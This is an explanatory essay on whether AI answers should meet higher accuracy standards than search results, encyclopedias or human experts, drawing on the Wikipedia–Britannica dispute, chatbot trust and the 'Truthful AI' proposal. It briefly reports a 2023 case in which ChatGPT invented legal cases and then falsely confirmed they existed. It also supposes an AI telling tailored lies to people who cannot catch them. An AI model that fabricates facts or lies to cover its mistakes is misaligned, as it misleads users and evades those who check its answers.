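# Should AI assertions be held to higher accuracy standards than the sources they replace?

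## What it means to hold an AI answer to a standard

People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions they used to take to search engines, encyclopedias, news sites and professionals. Chatbots answer in conversation, and the large search engines show a written summary above their results. Some of these answers are false, as are some encyclopedia entries and some doctors' opinions. A standard for AI answers would set how often a system may be wrong before people have good reason to object. It might require the system to be as accurate as the source it replaces, to be more accurate, or to stay under a fixed error rate however poor the alternatives are.

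If someone asks a traditional search engine how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, it returns ranked links that the reader must open and judge. The pages disagree. Britain's Food Standards Agency tells food businesses to use chilled rice within 24 hours. Fine Dining Lovers' *How long can you keep cooked rice* quotes a one-day limit from the NHS, the British health service, and three to five days from an American rice trade body. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, in *Treat your leftovers right*, allows two days. Tasting Table's *How Long Cooked Rice Can Safely Stay In The Refrigerator* cites three to four days from the US Department of Agriculture, and the NZ Herald cites four to six days from the US health department. Alibaba's *How Long Cooked Rice Keeps in Fridge* attributes a limit of "up to 1 week" to the NHS, about seven times what the NHS advises.

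An AI system instead gives a single direct answer, such as "three to four days", in place of the links or above them. One of the six pages is plainly wrong, but a reader can tolerate that because there are five others to compare it with. A direct answer that was wrong one time in six would be harder to tolerate, since nothing next to it would reveal the error. The stakes are modest but real, because bacterial spores in rice survive cooking and reheating does not destroy the toxins the bacteria go on to produce, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries.

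Even the error rate, the share of answers or claims that are false, depends on choices such as which guidance to check against and whether to count whole answers or separate claims. "Three to four days" for cooked food in the fridge is correct by American guidance and wrong by British guidance. If the reply also covers cooling, fridge temperature and reheating, and gets only the number of days wrong, the whole answer counts as false but only one of its four claims does.

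### Matching the old source, beating it, or meeting a fixed limit

Under a comparative standard, an AI answer is acceptable if it is at least as accurate as the baseline source, meaning the source the person would otherwise have used. An absolute standard sets a fixed limit on error, such as one false answer in a hundred, regardless of how accurate the alternatives are. An intermediate standard requires AI to beat the baseline source by some margin, for instance by making half as many errors. Which standard is strictest depends on the baseline source. A comparative standard is lax when that source is poor, but may be harder to meet than the fixed limit when the source is excellent.

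Transport regulators have already faced this choice. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two comparative rules. GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", measures a new system against existing or previous ones. Positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists other kinds of rules. Minimum endogenous mortality is close to an absolute standard, because it derives the permitted risk from the lowest natural death rate in the population, regardless of how the older technology performed. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the maker to keep reducing risk until doing so is no longer worth the effort.

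The usual argument for the comparative standard is that people die while we wait for perfection. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that crashes killed about 30,000 people a year in the United States, mostly through human error, and that demanding perfection might stop anyone from building driverless cars. It also concedes that makers might aim to be only as safe as the rule requires. Similarly, a company whose AI answers only have to be as accurate as the average web page has little reason to do better, unless something like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") keeps pushing it to reduce errors further.

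One can argue for an absolute standard because a false answer about a drug dose does the same damage whether or not the alternative was also bad. But it is hard to decide how high the standard should be. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked people how accurate AI tools must be before they would adopt them. Of the 170 who answered for both settings, 24.1% required the highest level of accuracy at work and 8.8% required it in their personal lives. A single threshold would be too low for some uses and unnecessarily high for others.

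The demand that AI make fewer errors than humans often starts as a feeling. In 2022 an algorithm for grading knee arthritis on X-rays misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, and the team members were surprised at how sceptical they became. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled the radiology department and reported the results in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*. The 44 staff in the analysis would tolerate errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers and in 6.8% from AI. Earlier tests had put the human error rate on this task at 10–14% and the algorithm's at 13%. The algorithm therefore roughly met a comparative standard, but its error rate was nearly twice what the staff would accept from AI. An absolute limit of 5% would have ruled out both the algorithm and the radiologists.

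This was an informal phone poll at a morning meeting, secretaries included, and it may not generalise. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany similar questions about predicting reoffending, job suitability and health behaviour. Respondents were strict with both algorithms and human experts, and the error rates they would tolerate did not differ consistently between the two. Wanting a margin does not by itself justify one. A better reason, if there is one, has to come from what people do with the answers.

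### Which source is the baseline?

A comparative standard is only as definite as the source it uses as a baseline, and people choose that baseline loosely. Collins, in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, observes that benchmark tests compare AI with how humans actually perform, while arguments about replacing humans tend to compare it with an ideal human, such as a first-rate physician with an excellent bedside manner. Many people asking about rice at nine in the evening have no physician to ask, ideal or otherwise, and would instead search or guess.

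A search can give different answers depending on how the user reads the results. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, put 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese search logs to three search engines, three chatbot models and three AI summaries built into search. Because a list of links doesn't give a single answer, they modeled two kinds of user. The "lazy" user takes the first result that gives a definite yes or no, and the "diligent" user takes the majority among the first three such results.

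When each system is scored only on the questions it answered definitely, all nine are about equally accurate, at 73.2% to 78.9%, and the chatbot model Qwen-Max scores highest. But Qwen-Max gave a definite answer to only 42.7% of the questions. If non-answers count as failures, its accuracy drops to 33.7%, the lowest of all, compared with 61.6–71.8% for the search engines with a lazy user. Whether Qwen-Max is as good as search therefore depends on whether a doubtful answer would have been better for the person than no answer.

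The comparative standard is harder to defend for questions whose true answer is no. On these questions, the lazy user of a search engine reached the right answer only 32–45% of the time, and diligence barely helped. An AI system could match that baseline while doing worse than a coin toss. The exact figures deserve some caution because Liu and colleagues used language models to label the search results, and those labels agreed with human judges in 80% of sampled cases. But the gap between yes and no questions is far too wide for labeling errors to account for it, and it is a strong argument for adding an absolute minimum accuracy to any comparative standard.

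An AI answer's citations don't reliably show which sources it replaced. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, with the ordinary results for the same 3,611 health questions, and found that the two presented largely different sources. Finding the baseline therefore requires looking at the links the person would have opened without the AI answer.

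### Release, liability and reliance

People set standards of accuracy for at least three purposes, and the right level need not be the same for each.

A developer or regulator deciding whether to release a system judges it as a whole, by its average performance, so comparative standards fit this decision well. An ethics commission appointed by the German government wrote in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Open Road Law Blog, *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough*, 2019). According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the United Nations and European Union rules on automated driving also take human performance as their baseline, but the UN rule is weakened by not tying that baseline to the conditions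 in which a system will drive. Averaging an AI system's accuracy over all questions has the same weakness, since the system can be excellent on film trivia and poor on medicines.

Liability concerns a particular answer and the person it harmed. The engineer Philip Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the public will judge driverless cars crash by crash, asking each time whether a human driver would have done better. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a positive risk balance (less harm overall than human drivers cause) as one criterion among several, alongside avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose an AI system makes half as many errors as ranked links do, but tells one user that cooked rice keeps for a fortnight. Its lower error rate is a reason to have released it, but a weak defence if that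 user gets food poisoning and any competent source would have answered correctly.

Readers decide for themselves whether to rely on an AI answer, and how accurate it needs to be depends on how accurate they would be without it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) model a person who must choose between her own judgment and an AI recommendation that differs from it. A rational person picks whichever has the higher expected payoff given the information she has. Other things being equal, someone who would be right 60% of the time alone should follow a hypothetical AI system that is right 80% of the time, but a food microbiologist who would be right more often than the system should not. Both might do better to check the Food Standards Agency's page, if the question matters enough to justify the extra minute.

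### The break-even error rate

An error that nobody believes misleads nobody. What a comparative standard should compare, then, is arguably the number of false beliefs that each source leaves behind. That depends on the error rate and also on error acceptance, the share of wrong answers that readers believe or act on:

false beliefs per question = error rate × error acceptance

For the AI system to leave people no worse informed than the baseline source did, its product must be no larger than the source's product:

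AI error rate × AI error acceptance ≤ source error rate × source error acceptance

Dividing both sides by AI error acceptance gives the highest error rate at which the AI system still breaks even:

break-even AI error rate = source error rate × source error acceptance ÷ AI error acceptance

In a hypothetical example, ranked links mislead 20% of the time, and readers accept half of those errors because they can see other results and may distrust the site. That produces ten false beliefs per hundred questions (0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10). If readers accept 90% of the errors in a direct AI answer, the AI system can err at most about 11% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.90) without producing more false beliefs than the links. An AI system that erred 15% of the time would be more accurate than the links but would produce more false beliefs (13.5 per hundred questions).

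A margin can therefore follow from the comparative standard itself, without any special distrust of machines. Its size depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If readers accept AI errors and link errors equally often, the break-even error rate is the source's own 20%. If they were warier of AI and accepted only a quarter of its errors, the AI system could err 40% of the time and do no more harm. Experiments are needed to show whether readers accept AI errors more or less often than link errors.

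Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, works backwards from an absolute limit on nurses' errors to calculate how accurate the AI must be. To keep errors below 10%, the AI must be right 89.4% of the time when novices do complex tasks and 80.6% of the time when experienced nurses do simple ones. These figures are illustrative, because the data on reliance come from 3,502 online workers predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima had to assume the effects of experience and complexity.

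In Tajima's basic model, people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, but real readers may catch some of the wrong advice. To keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 20%, the AI must be right 77.9% of the time in the basic model, but only 51.6% of the time if novices catch half of the bad recommendations they would otherwise have followed. Reliance in the model also rises by about two percentage points for every ten-point gain in the AI's accuracy. Error acceptance therefore changes slightly with accuracy, so one measurement of it won't hold at every accuracy level, but in the model this effect is too weak to stop errors from falling as accuracy rises.

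Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence, can make people accept more errors. The 2026 article *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the idea that fluent, assured text worsens the bias as plausible but untested.

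Calibration might help to bring error acceptance down. It is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A calibrated system can still be wrong often, but readers have some means of telling which answers to check. (Writers on clinical AI also speak of trust calibration, which *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating such systems, defines as the match between the clinician's confidence in the system and its actual reliability.)

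### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out severity, so it counts a reader who keeps rice a day too long the same as one who keeps it for two weeks. Guo and colleagues measure mistakes in reliance by the payoff people lose. Multiplying each side of the formula by its average harm per false belief would similarly account for severity. If the errors readers accept from the AI system did twice as much harm as those they accept from links, the break-even rate in the invented example would fall from about 11% to under 6%.

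The formula also leaves out true answers that people wrongly reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls this under-reliance, and calls the acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance. A reader who disbelieves everything an AI system tells her has an error acceptance of zero, which is a perfect result under the formula even though she has learned nothing. Tajima adds the missing term in a second model, where a nurse who overrides the AI can herself be wrong. In that model, experienced nurses often override the AI on simple tasks, and if their own judgment is right 70% of the time or less, no level of AI accuracy is high enough to meet the 10% limit.

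The formula also leaves out time saved. A direct answer takes seconds to read, and some people would never have opened the links. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a machine slightly less accurate than a radiologist might still be worth having in a department short of radiologists. The formula cannot settle that, because it has no term for X-rays that would otherwise go unread.

Finally, the formula treats a thousand people with a thousand different false beliefs as equal to a thousand people who share one. Two women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, whereas an AI system's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. In web search, Google handles 16 billion queries a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), so a wrong direct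 answer to a question that makes up one query in a million would go out 16,000 times a day. Readers of ranked links open different pages and pick up different mistakes, which a friend who read something else may notice. However, the company that runs the AI system can correct the answer for everyone at once if somebody spots the error and reports it.

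## Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica

People had a similar argument twenty years ago about Wikipedia, another free and convenient newcomer. The online encyclopedia, which anyone can edit, started in 2001 and was the 37th most visited website by the end of 2005. Critics doubted that unpaid and often anonymous volunteers could match the experts and editors of Encyclopaedia Britannica. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, welcomed the comparison, saying, "Our goal is to get to Britannica quality, or better." He was setting a comparative standard, with a demanding source as the baseline.

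### Nature's count

In December 2005 *Nature* published Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a survey by the journal's news staff of how the two encyclopedias covered science. The staff chose topics in advance from a wide range of disciplines, took each website's articles on them, and sent 50 pairs to experts, who did not know which article came from which encyclopedia. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and returned 42 usable reviews. The staff then counted the problems reported, leaving out some that the staff judged wouldn't matter to a general reader.

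Reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. Only eight of the 285 were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept, and each encyclopedia had four of those. The worst article was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. These are counts per article, so they don't measure what share of the claims were false. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, thought Britannica's errors would shock people. He told Nature that the findings were a reminder that "we have an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one."

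Nature concluded that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. Others went further, including Times Higher Education in *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005). Britannica pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies, and called that a large difference. Strictly, Wikipedia had missed Wales's goal, but nobody had decided in advance how large a shortfall would matter.

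### Britannica's rebuttal

Three months later the company demanded a full retraction. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) disputes dozens of the alleged errors and says Nature reviewed the wrong texts. The articles on Dolly the sheep and Stephen Wolfram came from old yearbooks, and the one on ethanol came from an encyclopedia for students. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then faulted it for omissions. For the aldol reaction, a process in organic chemistry, Nature had joined passages from two articles with a phrase of its own.

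The company also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers. One said Britannica had misspelled the Italian town of "Crotona", but the US Board on Geographic Names prefers Britannica's spelling, "Crotone". Another wanted a chemical equation in the article on the Haber-Bosch process, and Nature counted its absence as an omission.

Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It had compared the two encyclopedias' websites, and Britannica's own search page returned yearbook and student articles. It had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable. In a longer reply, Nature conceded that the merged aldol article may have confused its reviewer, but noted that two of the four errors found there were unrelated to the merging. It also found some of Britannica's objections odd. For example, a reviewer had said that Mendeleev was the 13th child in his family, not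 the 17th as Britannica had it. Britannica replied that he may have been the 13th or the 14th, but its article was wrong in either case.

Nature's argument for including yearbook articles was more convincing than Britannica's objection, because visitors to Britannica's website would have found them through its search box. Britannica's complaint about the lipids article is stronger, since a visitor could have read the other 5,650 words that the reviewer was not sent.

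Nature's main defence was that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes would have affected both equally. That answers a charge of bias, but shared mistakes can still make the gap look smaller than it is. Britannica disputed a little under half of the 123 errors attributed to it. If the reviewers had wrongly flagged 60 points in each encyclopedia, the true totals would be 102 for Wikipedia and 63 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have 62% more errors instead of 32%. If they had wrongly flagged the same proportion of each list, the gap would stay at 32%. To find out which is nearer the truth, someone would have had to check Wikipedia's list as critically as Britannica's editors checked their own.

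Wikipedia's volunteers started a correction project the day Nature released its list of errors, and 34 days later they reported that they had corrected all of them, according to *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's own newsletter. Britannica corrected the errors it accepted, and its spokesman said the company had already known about some of them.

### Fallis on what people would otherwise read

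Few people who look something up on Wikipedia would have opened Britannica instead. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, Fallis (2008) takes up the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer's suggestion that Wikipedia should be compared with the free websites a search engine would have returned. Fallis cites two studies that found plenty of false information on such sites, and argues that if Wikipedia is nearly as reliable as Britannica, it is presumably much more reliable than they are. However, he cites no study that directly compared Wikipedia with search results, and one of the two website studies dates from 1997, before Wikipedia existed.

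Fallis also thinks accuracy is only part of what makes a source good. He borrows three other criteria from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: power (how much people can learn from it), speed (how fast they can learn it) and fecundity (how many people can learn it). Wikipedia was several times larger than Britannica, quicker to update and free. Physicists likewise risk some accuracy to get results early when they read preprints that only the author has checked. How much accuracy to give up depends on the stakes. Someone choosing a medical treatment should check any encyclopedia against an independent source, though Fallis admits that people often use whatever is easiest to reach.

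Fallis also suspects that readers are warier of Wikipedia than of Britannica, whose accuracy they overestimate. By the break-even formula, Wikipedia's 162 errors would create no more false beliefs than Britannica's 123 if readers accepted them at most about 76% as often (123 ÷ 162). Fallis gives reasons to expect a difference in acceptance but does not measure it.

All of this seems to favour AI answers, which are fast, cover nearly everything and often replace a list of web pages of mixed quality. But Fallis's test becomes stricter as the alternatives improve. Wikipedia only had to be better than the websites of 2008, while an AI answer has to be better than a page of links that often includes Wikipedia.

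### Five ways to test a claim

In 2006, the philosopher P. D. Magnus complained that Wikipedia's editors remove the clues readers use to spot bad information, and Fallis tried to answer him. In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, Magnus (2009) replies that we can decide whether Wikipedia is good to have by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, but that we can't decide when to believe it that way.

An average error count is little help to readers deciding whether to trust a particular article. In Nature's data, Magnus found that Wikipedia had more error-free articles than Britannica, but also two that were worse than Britannica's worst. The standard deviation was 3.5 errors per article for Wikipedia and 2.4 for Britannica. Wikipedia articles also change from day to day. Magnus inserted 28 small falsehoods into biographies of philosophers, and other users corrected or flagged 10 of them within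 48 hours. In an earlier prank, Alex Halavais inserted 13 falsehoods from one account, and all were removed within three hours because a user who noticed one could look up the account's other edits.

Readers therefore have to judge individual claims. Magnus describes five ways they do this and argues that Wikipedia weakens all of them.

The first is authority. People believe a story because it appeared in the *New York Times*, usually without knowing anything about the reporter. Magnus and Fallis therefore agree that anonymous authors are not the real problem with Wikipedia. Magnus thinks the problem is that nobody controls the whole encyclopedia, so saying "it was in Wikipedia" is more like saying "someone in New York said it" than "it was in the *New York Times*".

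Readers also judge claims by their style, since somebody who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. On Wikipedia, however, an editor who knows only the house style can tidy up a careless claim until it looks like all the others. Fallis had objected that spelling and grammar mistakes don't predict inaccuracy. Magnus answers that writing like a physicist is subtler than spelling correctly.

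A reader can also judge whether a claim is plausible. Magnus imagines a plausibility test that accepts every true claim and rejects 95% of false ones. Given 100 true claims and 900 false ones, the test would accept all the true claims and 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the accepted claims would be false. If Wikipedia's editors have already deleted everything implausible, the reader sees only those 145 claims, and all of them seem plausible to her.

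Editing took away her evidence that the source was unreliable. She would not have spotted the 45 falsehoods on the unedited page either, but she would also have seen 855 absurd claims there and closed the page. Fallis fairly replies that some readers would have believed the absurd claims, and the editing protects them.

In Magnus's fourth method, a reader checks the parts of an article she already knows about and trusts the rest if those are right. Magnus calls this calibration, but "spot-checking" is clearer because calibration also means the match between stated confidence and accuracy. The method can fail on Wikipedia because someone who knows a little about black holes knows roughly what other readers know, and they will have corrected the same parts, but cranks could have written everything else.

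Finally, a reader can check whether other sources agree, which Magnus calls sampling. Many websites copy from Wikipedia, so their agreement may not be evidence that a claim is true. Fallis thought word-for-word copies were easy to recognise, but Magnus points out that Wikipedia keeps changing, so a page copied a year ago may no longer match the current article.

One source can be as reliable as another and still mislead more people. Suppose two sources each make 100 claims, ten of them false. A careful reader catches eight of the false claims in the first source because they are clumsy and odd, but only one in the second, where they read just like the true ones. Both sources have an error rate of 10%, but she comes away with two false beliefs from the first and nine from the second.

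### The same checks on a chatbot

Marchal, Chan and colleagues observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that language models now often take the place of search. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus applies the same five checks to chatbots and concludes that many of the checks don't work well there. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, so they are evidence about an early system.

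Magnus says that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models how people talk but has no separate model of the world, and so cannot care whether what it says is true. This is the weakest part of his case. He believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock because such listings are usually right, even though the website doesn't care about truth either.

His better argument is that a chatbot has no settled track record to rely on. Accuracy differs between chatbots, topics and wordings of the same question, and developers keep changing the systems. Philosophers also disagree about how much trust a track record could justify. Robertson, in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), argues that good inductive evidence can make it appropriate to trust an AI system nobody can explain. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), thinks it may sometimes be more rational to trust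 a chatbot than a person. Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), holds that generative AI is an "unsafe" source and that we cannot gain knowledge by trusting it. In epistemology, a belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. On that view, a low error rate might not be enough if a slightly different wording could easily have produced a false answer.

An AI answer can also gain authority from the pages it cites. According to *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), users without citations have only the model's own reliability to judge by. Citations help if the reader opens them and they support the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise answers in real conversations, cautions that a link may not support the claim it accompanies, and that an answer can invoke "research" or "experts" without linking to a source.

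Style is almost no help in judging whether a chatbot is right. People who sound like experts tend to be experts, because they learn the vocabulary along with the subject. A chatbot can produce the vocabulary whether or not it has the facts right. If it wrongly says that cooked rice keeps for a week, the sentence will be as fluent as the correct one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that the more convincing a chatbot's prose was, the less critically evaluators accepted its content. So readers may still be treating style as a sign of knowledge when they read a chatbot's answers.

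Readers can still reject claims that are implausible, such as that cooked rice keeps for six months. But "six days" sounds as sensible as "three days", and Magnus argues that a chatbot's tone doesn't help readers tell which is right, because it doesn't differ between a guess and an assertion as a sincere person's would.

Spot-checking a chatbot can make matters worse. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure label from his own papers in the philosophy of science. When he asked about it with no lead-in, the chatbot answered that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, the answer could be quite good, but when he then asked how the thesis was connected to it, the chatbot produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who had started with inductive risk to test the chatbot would have been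 reassured, and would also have prompted the false answer. Newer systems may handle this example better, but the general worry remains. A human expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does, but Magnus sees no reason to assume this of a chatbot.

The remaining method is to compare sources, but Magnus thinks that consulting the same chatbot several times, or several chatbots, gains little. Two different answers would at least show that one of them is wrong. Magnus gives the example of two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it answered that legal databases listed them, though it could not search any.

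Magnus asks why a reader who is going to consult ordinary sources too should bother with the chatbot. His earlier paper contains a good answer. It recommended using Wikipedia as a pointer to other sources, because following its links is often quicker than working through search results. An AI answer with sound links can be used the same way, but Magnus expects that people who want a quick answer will often stop at what the AI tells them.

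### Edit histories, talk pages and shared text

Wikipedia makes up for some of this by being open to inspection. Anyone can read an article's full editing history and the talk page where contributors argue about it, and a warning appears at the top of articles whose accuracy or neutrality is in dispute. Fallis concludes that Wikipedia is in many respects easier to verify than other sources. Magnus agrees that readers can detect a recent hoax from the history, but doubts that they can detect an urban myth that way. Contributors who believe the myth will keep refining it, so the history will look much like that of any improving article.

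Most readers never open these pages, as Fallis admits, but they still benefit because everyone reads the same text. When one suspicious reader fixes an error, later readers see the corrected version. The volunteers could work through Nature's list in 34 days because there was one article on each subject to correct.

A chatbot writes a new answer for each person. A user who points out a mistake about rice corrects it in her own conversation, but the next person to ask may get the same mistake. She can't look up what the chatbot told others last month, or whether anybody objected. Magnus suggested that people who link to a Wikipedia article should also link to the dated version they read. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a shared transcript, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that transcripts may omit the panels where a platform displays its sources. The company can change the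 system for everyone, but Magnus points out that when a notorious answer disappears, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot has improved in general or its developers have patched that one answer.

A chatbot with the same error rate as Wikipedia would probably give its readers more false beliefs, unless they were much warier than Wikipedia's readers. That is a reason to ask for either fewer errors from chatbots or better ways to check their answers. Fallis thought it would be easier to improve Wikipedia by helping readers check it than by reducing its errors. Writing a good article takes an expert much more work than flagging a doubtful passage or adding a link to a reliable introduction. It may also be easier to help readers check AI answers than to make those answers more accurate.

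People's experience with Wikipedia may be a poor guide to whether they will get used to chatbots. Magnus agrees that people mostly got over their old worries about Wikipedia, even though those worries were never fully answered. But Wikipedia also changed its policies in ways that made false information harder to insert. He does not know what the corresponding changes to a chatbot would be, or whether the companies would want to make them.

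## The "Truthful AI" proposal and the case for equal treatment

In *Truthful AI*, published about a year before ChatGPT came out, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that AI systems should meet a higher standard of truthfulness than people do. A leading language model at the time was GPT-3, whose output included the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They were more worried about later systems that might generate whatever statements made a sale or won a click, true or not.

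A year earlier, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. He was writing about tax, accidents, inventions and crime, but his principle suggests that a false answer from an AI should be judged by the same standard as one from a person.

### Negligent falsehoods

Laws against false statements often require proof that the speaker meant to deceive, that the falsehood did harm, or both. These are hard to prove for a chatbot, because it is unclear whether a system like GPT-3 has intentions, and tracing harm means following events long after the conversation. Evans and colleagues would therefore judge the statement itself, without requiring proof of intent or harm. They define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false" and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised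 as such.

Whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false depends on the stakes and on how confident it sounds. A claim that is more likely true than false can still fail the standard if the system presents it as certain. For example, "Cooked rice keeps for four days" is more likely to fail than "official advice ranges from one day to several".

Whether a false statement is negligent depends on what information the system had and what AI of the time could infer from it. If all the available evidence supported the statement, it was not negligent. But a company can't excuse a false statement by showing that its own system was too weak to avoid it, since that would give companies a reason to release weak systems. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim was negligent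 if almost all other AI sales systems would have given a more truthful answer about the same hats or expressed uncertainty.

This is a comparative standard, but its baseline is other AI systems rather than the source the person would otherwise have used. It rises automatically as AI improves. It can also be lax, because if every AI system repeats the same myth, none of them is negligent, even if the reader could have found the truth in any encyclopedia. Evans and colleagues note that systems with similar incentives may make similar false statements, and suggest that evaluators could build their own systems for comparison. Where falsehoods would be especially harmful, they would consider an absolute standard, with a minimum level of truthfulness that applies regardless of what AI can currently achieve, even if that kept AI out of some uses for a while.

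"Truthful AI" also considers requiring honesty, meaning that a system states only what it believes. But nobody can reliably tell what an AI system believes, if it believes anything. Training that rewards a useful falsehood and punishes dishonesty could also produce a system that believes the falsehood. Under a truthfulness standard, evaluators compare a system's statements with the world and can ignore its beliefs.

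Truthfulness is different from accuracy. A perfectly truthful system satisfies this condition:

for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true

The condition doesn't cover true statements that the system never makes, so a system that always stays silent meets it. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions it is asked and gets 90 right, while another answers only 40 of them and gets 39 right. The second is more truthful, because 2.5% of its answers are false compared with 10% of the first's, but its users get less than half as many correct answers. Evans and colleagues recognise this and say that developers must also aim for usefulness. A rule that punished only falsehoods would leave usefulness to the market.

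### Checks before and after release

Two kinds of institution would enforce the standard. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards.

A certifier could put a very large set of questions to the system and count the negligent falsehoods. The set would have to be that large because a system that produces an average of one per thousand questions has a 37% chance of answering a thousand without any, and a 5% chance of answering three thousand without any. Checking so many answers by hand would be too expensive, so other software would have to do much of the work. The test questions would also have to resemble what real users ask, or the system might be truthful in the test but not in use.

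A simple average would treat many small inaccuracies as equal to one outright falsehood. To prevent this, Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and calculating its badness as:

badness = (1 − accuracy)^*a*

A higher value of *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. If *a* is 1, ten claims that each score 0.9 are together as bad as one claim that scores 0. If *a* is 3, the ten claims are together only a hundredth as bad as that one.

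Certifiers could also search for a system's worst answers. Any system will probably make errors on some inputs, so Evans and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that a system should never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. A certifier would test this by asking follow-up questions after each error. ChatGPT would have failed this test in 2023, when it told one of the American lawyers that legal databases listed the cases it had invented.

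After release, an adjudicator would need a record of what the system said and in what context. Cheap software could handle most complaints, leaving the uncertain ones to expert panels or juries. The developer or the deployer would be responsible for a negligent statement, depending on whose failure caused it. Neither would be to blame for relying on an outside source they had good reason to trust. Adjudicators would see what real users ask, which certifiers can only guess at, but only after someone had received a false answer.

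### Are there good reasons to be stricter with AI?

Evans and colleagues give several reasons for demanding more of AI than of people. Some of these reasons support requiring a lower error rate, while others only support making somebody responsible for errors, so they are worth testing separately.

"Truthful AI" predicts that AI could meet strict standards with fewer drawbacks than people would face. A person who had to avoid all negligent falsehoods couldn't tell white lies, and even expert witnesses make mistakes after extensive training. Developers might build AI systems that cannot lie even when their owners want them to. Companies can also record everything an AI system says, whereas few people would accept constant recording of their own speech.

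The claim about ability was a forecast in 2021. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of Chinese search questions, chatbots that gave a definite answer were only about as accurate as search engines, though other models may do better. The claim about monitoring is only partly right, because recording a statement is easy but finding out whether it is true can be hard. Liu and colleagues used language models to label search results, and the labels differed from those of human judges in a fifth of sampled cases. A checker that unreliable could not enforce a limit of one false answer in a hundred.

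Scale is another reason. A person who wants to deceive millions of people usually has to tell them all the same thing, and some of them will know better. An AI system could tell each person a different lie, and tell the truth to anyone who knew enough to catch it. A company that wants its staff to lie also risks being exposed by one of them, which it avoids by using software instead.

This argument is strong for systems that have something to gain from deceiving people, such as automated sellers, but weaker for a system that gets the storage time for rice wrong by accident. For ordinary errors, scale matters because it lowers the cost of care per person. If a company spends £100,000 correcting a mistake that would otherwise reach ten million people, the correction costs a penny per person. No individual adviser could justify spending £100,000 on one fact, so it is reasonable to expect more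 checking from the company.

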